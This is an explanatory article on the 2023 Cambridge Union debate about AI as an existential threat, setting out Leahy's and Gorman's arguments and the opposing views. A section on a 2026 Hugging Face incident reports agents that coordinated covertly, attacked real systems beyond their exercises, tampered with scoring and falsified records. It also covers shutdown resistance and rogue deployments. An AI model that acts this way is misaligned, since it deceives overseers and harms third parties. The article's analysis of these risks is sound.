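# Connor Leahy at the Cambridge Union: the 2023 debate on AI as an existential threat

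## The debate, its motion and its speakers

On Thursday 12 October 2023 the Cambridge Union, a student debating society in England, debated the motion "This House Believes Artificial Intelligence Is An Existential Threat". Connor Leahy, who then ran the AI safety company Conjecture, opened for the motion. Rebecca Gorman, who ran the company Aligned AI, spoke second on the same side. "This House" is parliamentary language for the people in the room, who hear speakers for the motion (the proposition) and against it (the opposition) and then vote.

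The Union was founded in 1815, when several college debating societies merged and met in the back room of a pub. Its main debates take place on Thursday nights in term. *Michaelmas Term 2023* (2023), the Union's printed programme or "termcard" for that autumn, lists the AI motion second, a week after the yearly debate on confidence in the government. Later motions dealt with protest law, Margaret Thatcher, China and the American constitution, so the AI debate was part of a programme for a general student audience rather than for specialists.

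The existential risk from AI was in the news throughout 2023. In March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. In May hundreds of researchers and executives, including the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Leahy signed both. He also took part in the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November, about three weeks after the Cambridge debate.

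### What the motion means

An existential threat, in the strict sense, is a danger that could cause human extinction or permanently destroy humanity's future prospects. People also use the phrase loosely for a danger to a company, a profession or a political system. A war fought with autonomous weapons might kill millions of people without being an existential threat in the strict sense, because the survivors could rebuild.

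Superintelligence is AI that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". This is the best-known definition, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, as quoted in *McLaughlin 2nd Union Debate Poster Nov. 25 2020* (2020), a debate announcement from McLaughlin College at York University in Toronto. No such system existed in October 2023.

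Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its makers and users intend. It matters to the motion because a system could do great damage without ill will, by being very good at pursuing a goal nobody meant to give it. If people could no longer correct or stop such a system, they would have lost control of it.

The Cambridge Union described the motion as covering autonomous weapons, cancer-curing algorithms and "a malicious superintelligence", and asked whether AI would be "the end of us or the beginning of a new era". The scope was very wide, since autonomous weapons were already a practical concern for governments and the Red Cross, while superintelligence was a forecast. The word "malicious" also narrows the debate in a way that many people who worry about AI would resist, because they fear misaligned systems, which need not be malicious.

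The motion leaves open what its supporters had to prove. It could mean that AI as it stood in October 2023 already endangered humanity's survival, or that AI could come to do so as it grows more capable. Someone who thought GPT-4 harmless, but thought an uncontrollable superintelligence quite likely within a few decades, would have to vote against the motion on the first reading and for it on the second.

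Organisers elsewhere had worded their motions more tightly. McLaughlin College asked its speakers whether rapid advances in AI would "quite likely" endanger humanity's existence soon, which makes the motion a forecast. In June 2023 Munk Debates, a Canadian series, chose "AI research and development poses an existential threat" as the resolution for its *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023). That wording attributes the danger to the work of building AI, regardless of whether existing systems are dangerous.

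People would probably read the Cambridge motion as a claim about future danger too. A threat is a danger of something that has not happened yet, and people would call an asteroid on course for Earth a threat decades before it arrived. But the unqualified "is" lets an opponent accept much of the worry about future AI and still vote no.

### How the debate worked

A Union debate has six main speakers. Members can apply to be one of them, with applications opening every Sunday, so students often speak alongside politicians, professors and company directors. Guests at these Thursday debates know the motion well in advance, unlike speakers in the Union's separate competitive debating, where four teams of two learn the motion fifteen minutes before they start.

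The Cambridge Union's termcard describes two ways for the audience to join in. Audience members can stand and call out "point of information" to correct a speaker, ask for clarity or put a question, except during the first and last minutes of a speech. The speaker may accept or refuse. Audience members can also speak at greater length in two rounds of floor speeches, arguing for the motion, against it or in abstention. This motion's loose wording makes it easier to argue for abstaining.

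Realist Revolt's *Debating at Cambridge*, by a guest who debated nuclear weapons at the Union in January 2024, describes a hall laid out like Parliament, with room for 300 people and an aisle down the middle. Two teams of three face each other across the aisle. In the guest's debate, each speaker had ten minutes, and the members voted at the end. Speeches can run longer. The twelve main speeches from two debates in late 2025 lasted between just under nine and just under sixteen minutes, according to a list of the Union's YouTube videos on Hugging Face, a dataset-sharing site. Interruptions may account for part of the difference.

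From 3 to 12 October any student could attend the Union's events without being a member, and the AI debate fell on the last evening of that period. In the termcard's welcome, the Union recommended it to non-members as one of three events to try. The audience may therefore have included more newcomers than on a normal Thursday, so its reaction may not have been typical of the Union. It is unclear whether non-members could vote.

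### The speakers

For the six places the Cambridge Union listed five guests and one student, with an invitation to members to audition for the student's slot. Besides Leahy and Gorman, the guests were:

- Joanna Bryson, Professor of Ethics and Technology at the Hertie School in Berlin, who had advised the Red Cross on autonomous weapons and contributed to a parliamentary group on AI;
- Judy Wajcman, an emeritus professor of sociology at the London School of Economics, who led a project on women in data science and AI at the Alan Turing Institute and wrote *TechnoFeminism* and *Pressed for Time*;
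- Indra Joshi, a director at the data company Palantir responsible for health, research and AI, who had earlier been Director of AI at NHSX, the digital arm of England's health service.

The guests fit the Union's description of the motion fairly well. Bryson knew about weapons and Joshi about medicine, while Leahy and Gorman worked on alignment.

It is harder to work out which side each speaker took. A termcard shows only who was due to speak, and the columns in this one's online text are scrambled, so its layout is not a reliable guide to the sides. Leahy's biography comes after the heading "Opposition", although he spoke for the motion. The heading "Proposition" is directly above the names of Joshi and Leahy at the foot of the entry, but that doesn't establish Joshi's side. In the entry for "Britain Needs A New Thatcher", the same heading is directly above the name of Laura Pidcock, a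 former Labour MP and the national secretary of the People's Assembly Against Austerity, who is unlikely to have supported that motion.

The videos are better evidence, because the Union posts each main speech separately and normally gives the speaker's side and place in the order in the description. Two such descriptions from this debate survive in copies on other sites, both with a publication date of 22 October 2023. The description of Leahy's speech, Cambridge Union's *This House Believes Artificial Intelligence Is An Existential Threat* (2023), lists him as "First proposition", speaking at 8pm in the Debating Chamber. The description of Gorman's speech lists her as the "Second Proposition speaker".

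Only the places of Leahy and Gorman, who both spoke for the motion, can be confirmed. No video of Bryson, Wajcman, Joshi or the student has been found, and the student's name is unknown. If the line-up held and each side had its usual three speakers, only one place for the motion remained, so at least two of Bryson, Wajcman and Joshi must have opposed it. It is not known which two did, or whether all three did, and a guest may have dropped out and been replaced.

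The running order is also partly inferred. In the two debates from late 2025 on the Hugging Face list, the Union's uploads alternate between the sides, starting with the proposition. If the 2023 speakers alternated in the same way, an opponent of the motion spoke between Leahy and Gorman.

More of the debate may well be on YouTube. The Union's channel held 1,447 videos in January 2026, and a commenter on Leahy's speech mentioned "the following speakers", so that viewer had evidently heard some of them, in the chamber or online. A second copy of the speech's page, from the Cambridge Union, shows 12,477 views. There is no published transcript of the speech.

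### Leahy and Gorman

Leahy is a German-American AI researcher and entrepreneur who came to the subject by building language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. The Union introduced him as the man who "reverse-engineered" OpenAI's model GPT-2 at the age of 24. More exactly, in 2019, as a student, he built a setup in his dormitory room to train a model similar to GPT-2, while OpenAI was holding back the full version.

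In July 2020 he founded EleutherAI with Sid Black and Leo Gao. It began as a group of volunteers on the chat platform Discord who wanted to make an open version of GPT-3, GPT-2's much larger successor. That December the group released The Pile, a large collection of training text, and then a series of models that anybody could download. One of them, GPT-J-6B, was the largest open model of its type when it came out in June 2021. A larger one, GPT-NeoX-20B, followed in February 2022.

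In March 2022 Leahy co-founded Conjecture, a company for applied research on alignment, and he spoke in Cambridge as its chief executive. He led the company until 2026, and in March of that year he announced that the project was coming to an end and that he was joining ControlAI, a non-profit he had previously advised, which works to prevent human extinction from superintelligence. He is now its US Director, and in that role he discussed banning superintelligence outright on the Modern CTO podcast, in the episode *Confronting Plummeting Birth Rates & Banning Superintelligence with Connor Leahy*. That 2026 interview is not evidence of what he told the House in 2023, and neither are his many other talks and articles.

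Gorman founded Aligned AI and was its chief executive. The Cambridge Union described the firm as an IT consulting group that works to keep AI "in alignment with human ethics and values", a broader aim than getting a system to do what its makers and users intend. The Union's notes also mention her place on a 2023 list of a hundred women advancing AI, a nomination for an award in AI ethics and her membership of a founders' forum run by *Fortune*. Both confirmed speakers for the motion ran companies that worked on the problem they were warning about, which gave them first-hand knowledge of it and a commercial interest in having other people take it seriously.

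### A similar debate with Max Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn

The physicist Max Tegmark and the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn were among the speakers at a separate debate on a very similar motion, apparently held at the Oxford Union in the same term. The two debates are easy to confuse because the transcription service Sozai hosts a machine transcript of one speech from the Tegmark and Tallinn debate under the title "YouTube Video — Transcript". The transcript gives Tallinn's name as "John Tan" and Tegmark's as "Max Techark".

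The evidence for Oxford is good but circumstantial, since the transcript gives no date or place. The speaker addresses a "Madam President", mentions talking to Tegmark at dinner and asks the audience to vote as they walk through the doors. The Oxford Union's *Hilary Term*, the programme for early 2024, describes a weekly dinner with the speakers and a vote in which members leave through a door for the ayes or a door for the noes. It lists no AI debate for that term, which suggests the debate took place the term before. The Oxford student newspaper Cherwell reported that Tegmark would debate in the Oxford chamber in Michaelmas 2023, when Disha Hegde was president.

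The opening opposition speaker in another debate used an ambiguity that the Cambridge motion shares, over whether AI has to be a threat now or could become one later. He conceded that AI might one day become an existential threat, but argued that the House should vote no because it was not one now.

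## The case for the motion: Connor Leahy and Rebecca Gorman

Leahy thought AI was already a threat. In June 2023, four months before the Cambridge debate, Spencer Greenberg interviewed him for the Clearer Thinking podcast episode *Will AI destroy civilization in the near future?* Leahy said that people had to worry about the danger now rather than in a hundred years. The interview sets out his case from that period in detail, but it is not a record of what he said in Cambridge.

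### Viewers' accounts of Leahy's speech

There is no transcript of the opening speech to draw on, so the main evidence of its content is the comments under copies of the Cambridge Union's video. One viewer recalled Leahy saying that AI's involvement in legal matters was inevitable. Another mentioned a "doomsday scenario" he had laid out, which suggests that he described how a catastrophe might happen as well as arguing that one was possible.

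Under a second copy of the Cambridge Union's page, a viewer asked how AI would stop someone pulling the plug. Leahy may not have addressed this, or may have failed to convince that viewer. Other commenters wrote about nuclear war, climate change and corporate greed, but these may have been their own opinions. None of the commenters recorded what he asked the audience to do.

### Leahy's argument in June 2023

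In the interview, Leahy first argued that humans, rather than chimpanzees, control the planet because intelligence lets them build technology and change their surroundings to suit their goals. He saw no reason for machine intelligence to stop at the human level. The human brain is limited in size and runs on about 20 watts, while computers can have more memory and more power, and programs are easy to copy.

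Leahy next argues that a very capable system would tend to acquire energy, money and knowledge, because they are useful for almost any goal, and would push aside anyone in its way. The system wouldn't have to hate people to do this. When people build a dam and flood a valley, the ants there die, even though the builders don't hate ants.

Greenberg raised the common objection that people could simply turn a dangerous system off. Leahy answered partly with an old thought experiment about a robot ordered to fetch coffee as fast as possible. The robot can't fetch coffee if its owner turns it off. If it ranks its options only by whether they lead to coffee, it will therefore stop the owner from reaching the off button, even without any fear of death or wish to live. A robot that also gave weight to its owner's wish to stop it might leave the button alone. Conjecture was trying to make systems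 that accept correction, but Leahy thought nobody yet knew how to build in such priorities.

His newer answer was that people would not press the button. Companies' valuations depended on deploying AI widely, and hobbyists were running open models on their own computers, so there might be no single button to press. People would also have to notice that something was wrong.

Leahy doubted that they would, because of how developers make neural networks, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. Programmers write ordinary software line by line, and can usually find the line that caused a fault. A neural network is made by a training process that adjusts billions of numbers, which nobody chooses individually. Leahy said that developers had "no idea" how the results worked. When Greenberg called this an exaggeration, Leahy changed it only to "basically no idea". Researchers could trace some connections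 inside a network, but they could not explain why GPT-4 had given a particular answer or predict what it would do in a new situation. As evidence, Leahy pointed out that OpenAI had tried very hard to stop ChatGPT from saying bad things, but Twitter users had got round the restrictions in two hours.

Leahy agreed that a very intelligent system would understand that nobody wanted it to wreck the house for a cup of coffee, but he doubted that it would care. ChatGPT could already describe its makers' intentions quite well, yet it would stop following them when a user found the right prompt. Developers could not read a system's priorities from its numbers, so they could only try it out and see how it behaved. He thought this might be acceptable for a chatbot, but not for a powerful system that acted on its own.

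Leahy worried most about agents, which take actions as well as answering questions. AutoGPT, then a new program, turned GPT-4 into an agent by running it in a loop. The program gave the model a goal and prompted it for a list of steps, then for an action towards the first step, such as a web search. It carried out the search, passed the results back to the model, stored useful findings in a memory and prompted the model for the next action. By default the user had to approve each action, but a continuous mode removed that check. The program's example goal was to make as much money as possible. Leahy thought AutoGPT itself was too primitive to be dangerous, but said he expected more capable systems of this type to end the world.

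Leahy disliked giving detailed scenarios, because listeners who found a fault in one detail would dismiss the whole danger. Instead he asked Greenberg to imagine a thousand copies of a system as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann, tireless and without scruples, all trying to maximise money. They might trade shares, but might also steal or blackmail. Greenberg suggested breaking the problem into stages. The thousand systems could plausibly make a billion dollars, use the money to create a hundred thousand more systems, and then build an army of drones.

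Leahy said he could not predict a chess champion's next move, but he could predict that the champion would beat him. His argument therefore did not depend on a particular sequence of steps, which would be less likely than any one step in it. If each of five steps has an 80 per cent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all five is only about one in three. The chess comparison assumes that the contest with AI would be as one-sided as that game, which is a large part of what his critics dispute. The people trying to stop a dangerous system might have capable AI systems of their own.

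Greenberg also pointed out that people who want money are not usually willing to end all life on Earth to get it. Leahy answered that most people dislike hurting others, and that most stop trying after a certain amount of effort. Because developers train AI to get high scores, he expected AI systems to be more like speedrunners, hobbyists who go to extraordinary lengths to finish a video game a little faster. This is one of the less certain parts of his case, since a system trained to get high scores will not necessarily pursue a goal without limit. Leahy accepted that a "lazy AI" was possible, but said that developers did not know how to build one and were not trying to.

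Leahy argued mostly by extrapolation that the danger was near. In his view, GPT-4 was an early system built with crude methods, and models kept improving as developers added data and computing power. He forecast that every two years would bring at least as much progress as the two years before, and said sceptics had to explain why progress would stop. Greenberg replied that people had often predicted the end of the world and had always been wrong. Leahy compared this to the reasoning of a turkey that thinks the farmer is its best friend until Thanksgiving.

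Leahy expected one of several outcomes in the next couple of years. Agents might become powerful enough to kill everyone, progress might slow down or come under government control, or companies might build partly controllable systems that would be disastrous if they leaked. By late 2026 agents had become far more capable, as he had forecast, but the worst outcome had not happened. That doesn't refute him, because he had allowed for the others, but a forecast that allows for so many outcomes is hard to get wrong.

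Leahy wanted governments to stop companies from building AI that could match or exceed people in general, and he urged listeners to talk to their friends and political representatives about it. At Conjecture he was also working on "cognitive emulation", a plan for software that would solve problems the way humans do and record its reasoning for people to check. He admitted that this would not solve alignment, because the software would still carry out harmful instructions. By 2026 he wanted to make it a crime to try to build superintelligence, as he told Modern CTO. He compared AI development to driving in thick fog with a cliff somewhere ahead, where the only safe choices are to stop or crawl.

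### Gorman's speech

More is known about Gorman's speech, though only from one viewer, who listed six of her points under the Cambridge Union's video. The first was that AI does not always do what people intend. Her example was that AI applications meant to make social media more entertaining had caused deaths among teenagers. She also said that AI had been used on a large scale for 20 years and had benefited some people and harmed others.

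Another viewer asked how these systems kill teenagers, and the surviving comments contain no answer. Even if Gorman was right about the deaths, they would not show that AI threatens humanity's survival. She also said that machine learning fails in "edge cases", meaning unusual situations, and gave the example of letting AI decide when to fire nuclear missiles. Nuclear crises are rare, so a system would have few real examples to learn from and could work well for years, then fail when it mattered most. She added that people were using AI for purposes it was not built for.

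In his interview, Leahy feared that a very capable system would take power from people, whereas in Gorman's example people hand a decision to a system that is not good enough to make it. Her case doesn't depend on superintelligence, so it was easier to defend given the technology of 2023. But it is also easier to answer, because governments can decide to keep AI away from nuclear launches. Also, even a nuclear war might not be an existential catastrophe in the strict sense.

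Gorman proposed building AI that follows instructions and then giving it good ones. A viewer called Antonio Vergine objected that a system could do exactly what people asked and still cause unforeseen harm. It might end world hunger, for example, while harming something else. He compared this to chess programs, whose best moves can look terrible to people who can't see far enough ahead. If people couldn't follow an AI system's reasoning, they wouldn't know whether a strange plan was brilliant or disastrous.

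The objection is a good one because people can only write a safe instruction if they can foresee what might go wrong. Leahy had admitted to Greenberg that his own design had a similar problem, and that if someone asked it to shoot them in the foot, it would take off the whole leg. But a system that reliably followed instructions would also stop when told to, so people could correct a bad instruction if they noticed the harm in time.

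No third speech for the motion has turned up. Joanna Bryson may have been due to give it, because the Cambridge Union's termcard lists her just before Gorman and above the heading "Opposition". In the entry for the China debate, the guests above that heading seem to support the motion. But the text's columns are scrambled, so the listing order is weak evidence of Bryson's side, and the termcard does not describe what she argued.

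### The Hugging Face incident

Leahy and Gorman both argued that AI systems do things their makers don't intend. Leahy also argued that people might be unable to stop such systems. An incident in July 2026 is relevant to both claims. OpenAI had given agents a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym, and hundreds of the agents attacked the real systems of the sharing platform Hugging Face.

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and the safety group Redwood Research found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other, were communicating on an unsanctioned message board. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, wrote in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents used the board to help each other cheat in the exercises, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

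The agents' motives were quite close to what Leahy had described in 2023. They had a narrow goal, to pass the exercises, and they sought information and access because these seemed useful for it. The most common reason they gave for joining the attack was to learn how the automatic scoring worked so that they could trick or tamper with it. Some also tried to falsify records of their actions. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI did not know at the time that its agents were hacking Hugging Face. This supports Leahy's point that an off switch is useless if nobody notices the problem.

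Other findings fit his argument less well. Some agents deliberately ended their own runs to get information for the rest, which is not how the coffee robot behaves. Greenblatt also found that the agents were mainly trying to fool the scoring system and rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. At least one agent called the activity malicious and decided not to take part, according to a passage a reader quoted in the discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning* on the forum LessWrong.

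Another reader there blamed the exercises for much of the behaviour, noting the investigators' estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs were impossible to exploit in the intended way. An agent given an impossible exercise can only fail or cheat. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* also describes the model mainly responsible as an internal research prototype that the company did not intend to release. The incident is therefore not a good guide to how often ordinary products behave like this, although people sometimes give those products impossible tasks too.

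The investigation had limits. Nearly all of its data came from 7 to 13 July, but agents had been using unsanctioned message boards since May, and the compromise of OpenAI's systems continued after 13 July. The investigators could not query the main model. They also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the records, and that model was responsible for roughly 5 per cent of the activity studied.

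The incident was a serious failure of containment and monitoring, but not a loss of control in the strict sense, because people could still stop the main model. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted it, and restricted even its own researchers' access.

### From incidents to extinction

Greenberg told Leahy there was a gap between AI systems doing bad things and everyone dying, and the Hugging Face incident does not close it. To threaten humanity's survival, agents would have to keep running while people tried to shut them down. They would also need computing power that nobody could cut off and a way to kill or permanently overpower billions of people.

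METR had examined the first of these problems earlier in the year by assessing the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. According to a summary of its *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", in which they would operate without permission, but could not make them highly robust against active efforts to shut them down. The assessment predated the July incident and did not cover ways AI might weaken human control indirectly, without seizing power.

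The evidence is therefore much stronger for Leahy's claim that capable systems will pursue goals in harmful ways than for his claim that people will be unable to stop them. Regularly testing whether agents can survive a determined attempt to shut them down would help settle the second claim. His case would be stronger if agents got better at this with each generation, and weaker if they kept failing while improving at other things. Researchers could also repeat the ExploitGym exercises without the impossible ones to see how much cheating remained.

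An investigator of the Hugging Face incident wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that it was a major warning shot and might be the last. Leahy doubts that warning shots help much unless campaigners have already prepared the public and drafted the laws. He told Modern CTO in 2026 that a new one came every two months and nothing had happened as a result. In 2023 he had told Greenberg that people can only react to exponential growth too early or too late, so waiting for conclusive evidence would mean acting too late. That is a reason to take precautions while the evidence is incomplete, but it does not make the motion more likely to be true.

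## The case against the motion and the audience's response

No recording, transcript or summary of an opposition speech has turned up. The only surviving remark about those speeches is a viewer's comment under Cambridge Union's *Connor Leahy* (2023), the video of his opening. The viewer thought Leahy had argued solidly and complained that "none of the following speakers" answered any of his points. The viewer was clearly an admirer, and the following speakers included Leahy's ally Gorman, so the comment is weak evidence of how well the opposition did. The other guests' published views are a better guide to their opinions, but don't establish what they said that evening.

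### The other guests' published views

Judy Wajcman has spent her career arguing against the idea that technology drives society by itself. In 1985 she and Donald MacKenzie edited a book subtitled *How the Refrigerator Got Its Hum*. They observed that social scientists had concentrated on the effects of technology and neglected the earlier question of what shapes it (Pittinsky, 2019, *The Social Shaping of Technology (SST)*). The later edition, *The social shaping of technology* (MacKenzie and Wajcman, 1999), challenges the belief that technology follows its own logic, so that people may welcome it or protest but cannot fundamentally alter it.

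Someone with this view could object to the Cambridge motion's wording, which presents AI as the threat and omits the companies that build it. But Leahy also thought people could change the course of AI, since he wanted governments to stop companies from building the most powerful systems. He and Wajcman differ more over what AI will be able to do.

Wajcman addressed that question in early 2025, in an interview for *Will AI free us from work?*, an episode of the London School of Economics podcast LSE iQ. The interviewer read out a claim by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, that almost every AI expert he knew expected machines to exceed human intelligence. Wajcman shook her head and said that developers could not even remove bias about gender, race and age from their algorithms, and that the systems made things up. She added that technical discussions treat intelligence as individual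 and functional, when much of it is collective or emotional.

Bias and invented facts were real faults in the systems of early 2025, but they are weak evidence about the limits of later ones. A system can be unreliable at some tasks and dangerously good at others. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 did not need emotional intelligence. Wajcman's point about collective intelligence is a fair criticism of how engineers use the word "intelligence", but Leahy's argument depends on what a system can achieve, whether or not it thinks like a person.

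Wajcman's main worry in the interview was the "phenomenal power and control" that she said five companies had over the design of technology. A senior Apple executive had told her over lunch about a feature that would send people a weekly report of the hours they spent on their devices. He regarded this as a solution, but she thought it left users to deal with a problem that designers had created. In *AI will be good for diagnostics, but not for educating kids* (Wajcman and Mallett, 2025), she said it disturbed her that people pictured the future in terms of technology rather than the society and politics they would want.

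Joanna Bryson has argued that AI is a product and that its makers must be held responsible for what it does. Which side she took in Cambridge is unconfirmed, and this view could support either. An opponent of the motion could argue that existing law can already deal with dangerous products, while a supporter could argue that companies are building a product that might kill everyone and that nobody is holding them responsible.

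Indra Joshi's work in health care would have equipped her to talk about AI's medical benefits. According to the Cambridge Union, it included a place on a World Health Organization advisory group. There is no evidence that she or anyone else discussed those benefits. Wajcman has welcomed AI for reading scans and diagnosing cancer, but doubted that it would be good for teaching children or replacing nurses in care homes.

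Medical benefits would not refute the motion, because the ability that makes a system useful can also make it dangerous. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI system designed to find medicines. In 2022 a team showed that it could easily generate thousands of possible chemical weapons, some potentially deadlier than any known. Benefits count against the motion only if they make a catastrophe less likely, for instance if AI does more to prevent pandemics than to cause them.

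### People and companies as the danger

A speaker could grant that AI is dangerous and still oppose the motion by arguing that the danger comes from people. Swoboda and colleagues call this the Argument from Human Frailty. According to this argument, AI can threaten humanity only in combination with human failings, such as careless design, blind trust, malice or weak regulation. Society already has good reasons to reduce these failings, and doing so would also reduce the danger from AI. There would then be little need to spend much effort on scenarios in which a superintelligence takes over.

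Some experts worry more about people than about machines. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) asked AI experts for the top misconception about catastrophic risk. One survey respondent answered that the pressing problem was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways", not an evil AI. Another thought the biggest risk was that people would rule out a catastrophe as impossible.

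A larger survey of 272 experts, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), asked them to choose the three risks, out of 24, that worried them most for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first (26.8 per cent), followed by the centralisation of power (23.5 per cent) and disinformation (22.1 per cent). All three are largely things that people do with AI, but "dangerous capabilities" came close behind at 21.6 per cent. The experts were choosing among harms of any size over five years, so their answers don't show what they thought about extinction.

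The proposition's best reply is that the motion is not about who would be to blame. If a small group used AI to design a pathogen and wiped out humanity, AI would have been an existential threat even though people had misused it. Nuclear weapons are likewise a threat even though somebody has to launch them. This argument seems to persuade audiences. In *some thoughts from a university ai debate*, an organiser of another debate wrote that conversations afterwards suggested the most convincing danger was the misuse of AI for biological attacks. Opponents who stress human malice may therefore win votes for the proposition.

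The objection is harder to apply to agents that do things nobody asked for. Its defenders can say that people were careless to give those agents so much freedom. But Swoboda and colleagues point out that almost any technological disaster can be traced back to a human failing. The claim would then be true but useless, because it would not show which failings to correct. Finding that out may require studying the takeover scenarios that the objection dismisses.

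A more hopeful version of the argument is that people will have many chances to step in. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about an all-powerful doomsday computer was "don't build one". Blake Richards and others argued in 2023 that until the whole economy ran automatically, a superintelligence would depend on people for its energy and chips, and so would have a reason to keep them alive. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, raised the off-switch objection that Greenberg later put to Leahy. By 2023 he too thought that AI posed an existential risk, though mainly through malicious use.

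Swoboda and colleagues reply that a superintelligence could make money on financial markets, manipulate public opinion and get resources without human help. That is plausible, but largely because a superintelligence is by definition far better than people at nearly everything. Human intervention may well work against weaker systems, and METR's finding in early 2026 that rogue agents could not robustly resist a shutdown gives the optimists some support. One of the paper's writers, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, the group behind the 2023 pause letter, so the paper does not come from a neutral source.

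### Present harms

Many critics in 2023 thought that talk of extinction was doing damage. That June, an editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI already posed risks. *Big bang, low bar*, an article that disputes the editorial, quotes its conclusion that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". The AI researcher Timnit Gebru called warnings of extinction a diversion by people who were investing heavily in AI companies. Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch wanted attention on known problems, including misinformation, biased data and the loss of privacy.

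The objection is most persuasive when it concerns institutions. Legislators have limited time, and a company that warns about a future superintelligence can look responsible while avoiding rules on the products it already sells. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* adds that rich countries' fears about the future can draw in investment while people elsewhere suffer in the present. It gives the example of online misinformation in Kenya, which predates chatbots like ChatGPT. It also reports that the House of Lords, the upper chamber of the British Parliament, found that fears for human existence were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers, though the Lords did not rule out a catastrophe.

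None of this shows that the motion is false. Someone could believe that AI may end humanity and also that politicians should deal with biased algorithms first. The proposition could therefore accept the complaint about priorities and still ask the audience to vote for the motion. It could also dispute the assumption that worrying about one danger makes people worry less about another.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested that assumption on individuals in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. Some participants read five headlines, with short introductory texts, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control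 group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing would not affect the answers.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how serious they would be. As expected, the headlines about extinction raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but they did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms. In the third experiment, participants rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them, whichever headlines they had read. They thought the two would be about equally serious if they happened.

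One contrary result came from the second experiment, in which people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses, which raises the risk of chance findings, this result just missed the usual 0.05 threshold for significance (p = 0.051). In the larger third experiment, ratings were 0.11 points higher, well within the range of chance. That makes the earlier drop look like a fluke, although the third experiment had no British participants and so could not show whether British readers react differently.

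The study is good evidence against the idea that a few alarming headlines make people stop caring about bias or misinformation. It did not measure the effect of years of such coverage, or what governments and funders do. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction, and cites work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues arguing that influential plans for governing AI can obscure documented harms.

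The evidence about governments is more anecdotal. Swoboda and colleagues note that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed laws against deepfakes and vetoed a bill aimed at catastrophic risks. President Biden's executive order on AI also covered bias, fraud and job losses. A few American examples cannot settle the matter, and Swoboda and colleagues concede that some choices do conflict. Cleaning biased material out of training data, for example, might do nothing to prevent a takeover. Comparing research budgets and parliamentary time before and after 2023 would better test the institutional objection.

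The two kinds of danger may also overlap. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that existing systems could plausibly worsen known threats to humanity without superintelligence. Gorman's example, AI deciding when to fire nuclear missiles, is a danger of this type. On that view, some work on present systems also addresses existential risk.

### The vote and the viewers' comments

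The result of the Cambridge vote is unknown. Neither of the Cambridge Union's two surviving video descriptions gives a count, and web searches, including one for coverage in the student newspaper Varsity, found no report of the result. There is no known record of the floor speeches either.

Online viewers mostly liked Leahy's speech. A June 2024 copy of the video's page shows 21 comments, 20 of them legible. About seven praise him or agree with him, and one calls the speech "an exceptional proposition". Two commenters thought it was already too late to avoid disaster. A sceptic, who wrote that they worked to survive and had no time for the subject, dismissed it as "rich kids problems", a blunt form of the objection about present harms. Another viewer complained that an AI assistant had got simple facts wrong four times in a row.

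Gorman's video drew fewer comments. One viewer wrote that she had not put their mind at ease. Another, commenting on Cambridge Union's *Rebecca Gorman* (2023), said it would take only one person to make a mistake and that somebody was bound to use AI for their own ends.

The people who commented on Leahy's video are not a sample of the audience in the hall. The video had only about one comment for every 600 views, and people with strong feelings are more likely to write one. Many commenters had probably clicked because they already knew his name, including one who came just to see him in a suit. They could also praise Leahy without hearing the other side, whereas the audience in the hall heard both sides before voting.

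### Two other votes in 2023

An audience had already rejected a similar claim in the Union's building that year. Four speakers debated whether AI would destroy the human race at the first Cambridge Tech Week, a festival that used the building for some of its events. Jesus College, Cambridge's *Could AI destroy humanity?* gives the result as 81 to 39 against.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, of the university's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, argued that a future AI might well wipe out humanity. Brian Mullins of the company Mind Foundry replied that AI would make people less likely to harm themselves. The fourth speaker, Julian Huppert, read out speeches and jokes written by ChatGPT and asked the audience to vote no. He called this partly an entertaining joke, so some people may have voted for the performance rather than the argument.

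The wording probably mattered more. Someone who saw a one-in-ten chance that AI would destroy humanity should have voted no at Tech Week, because destruction was unlikely, but could have voted yes in October, because a one-in-ten chance of extinction is a serious threat. The Tech Week result is therefore weak evidence of how the October audience voted. It also doesn't show whether the speakers persuaded anyone, because Jesus College, Cambridge reports no vote from before the debate.

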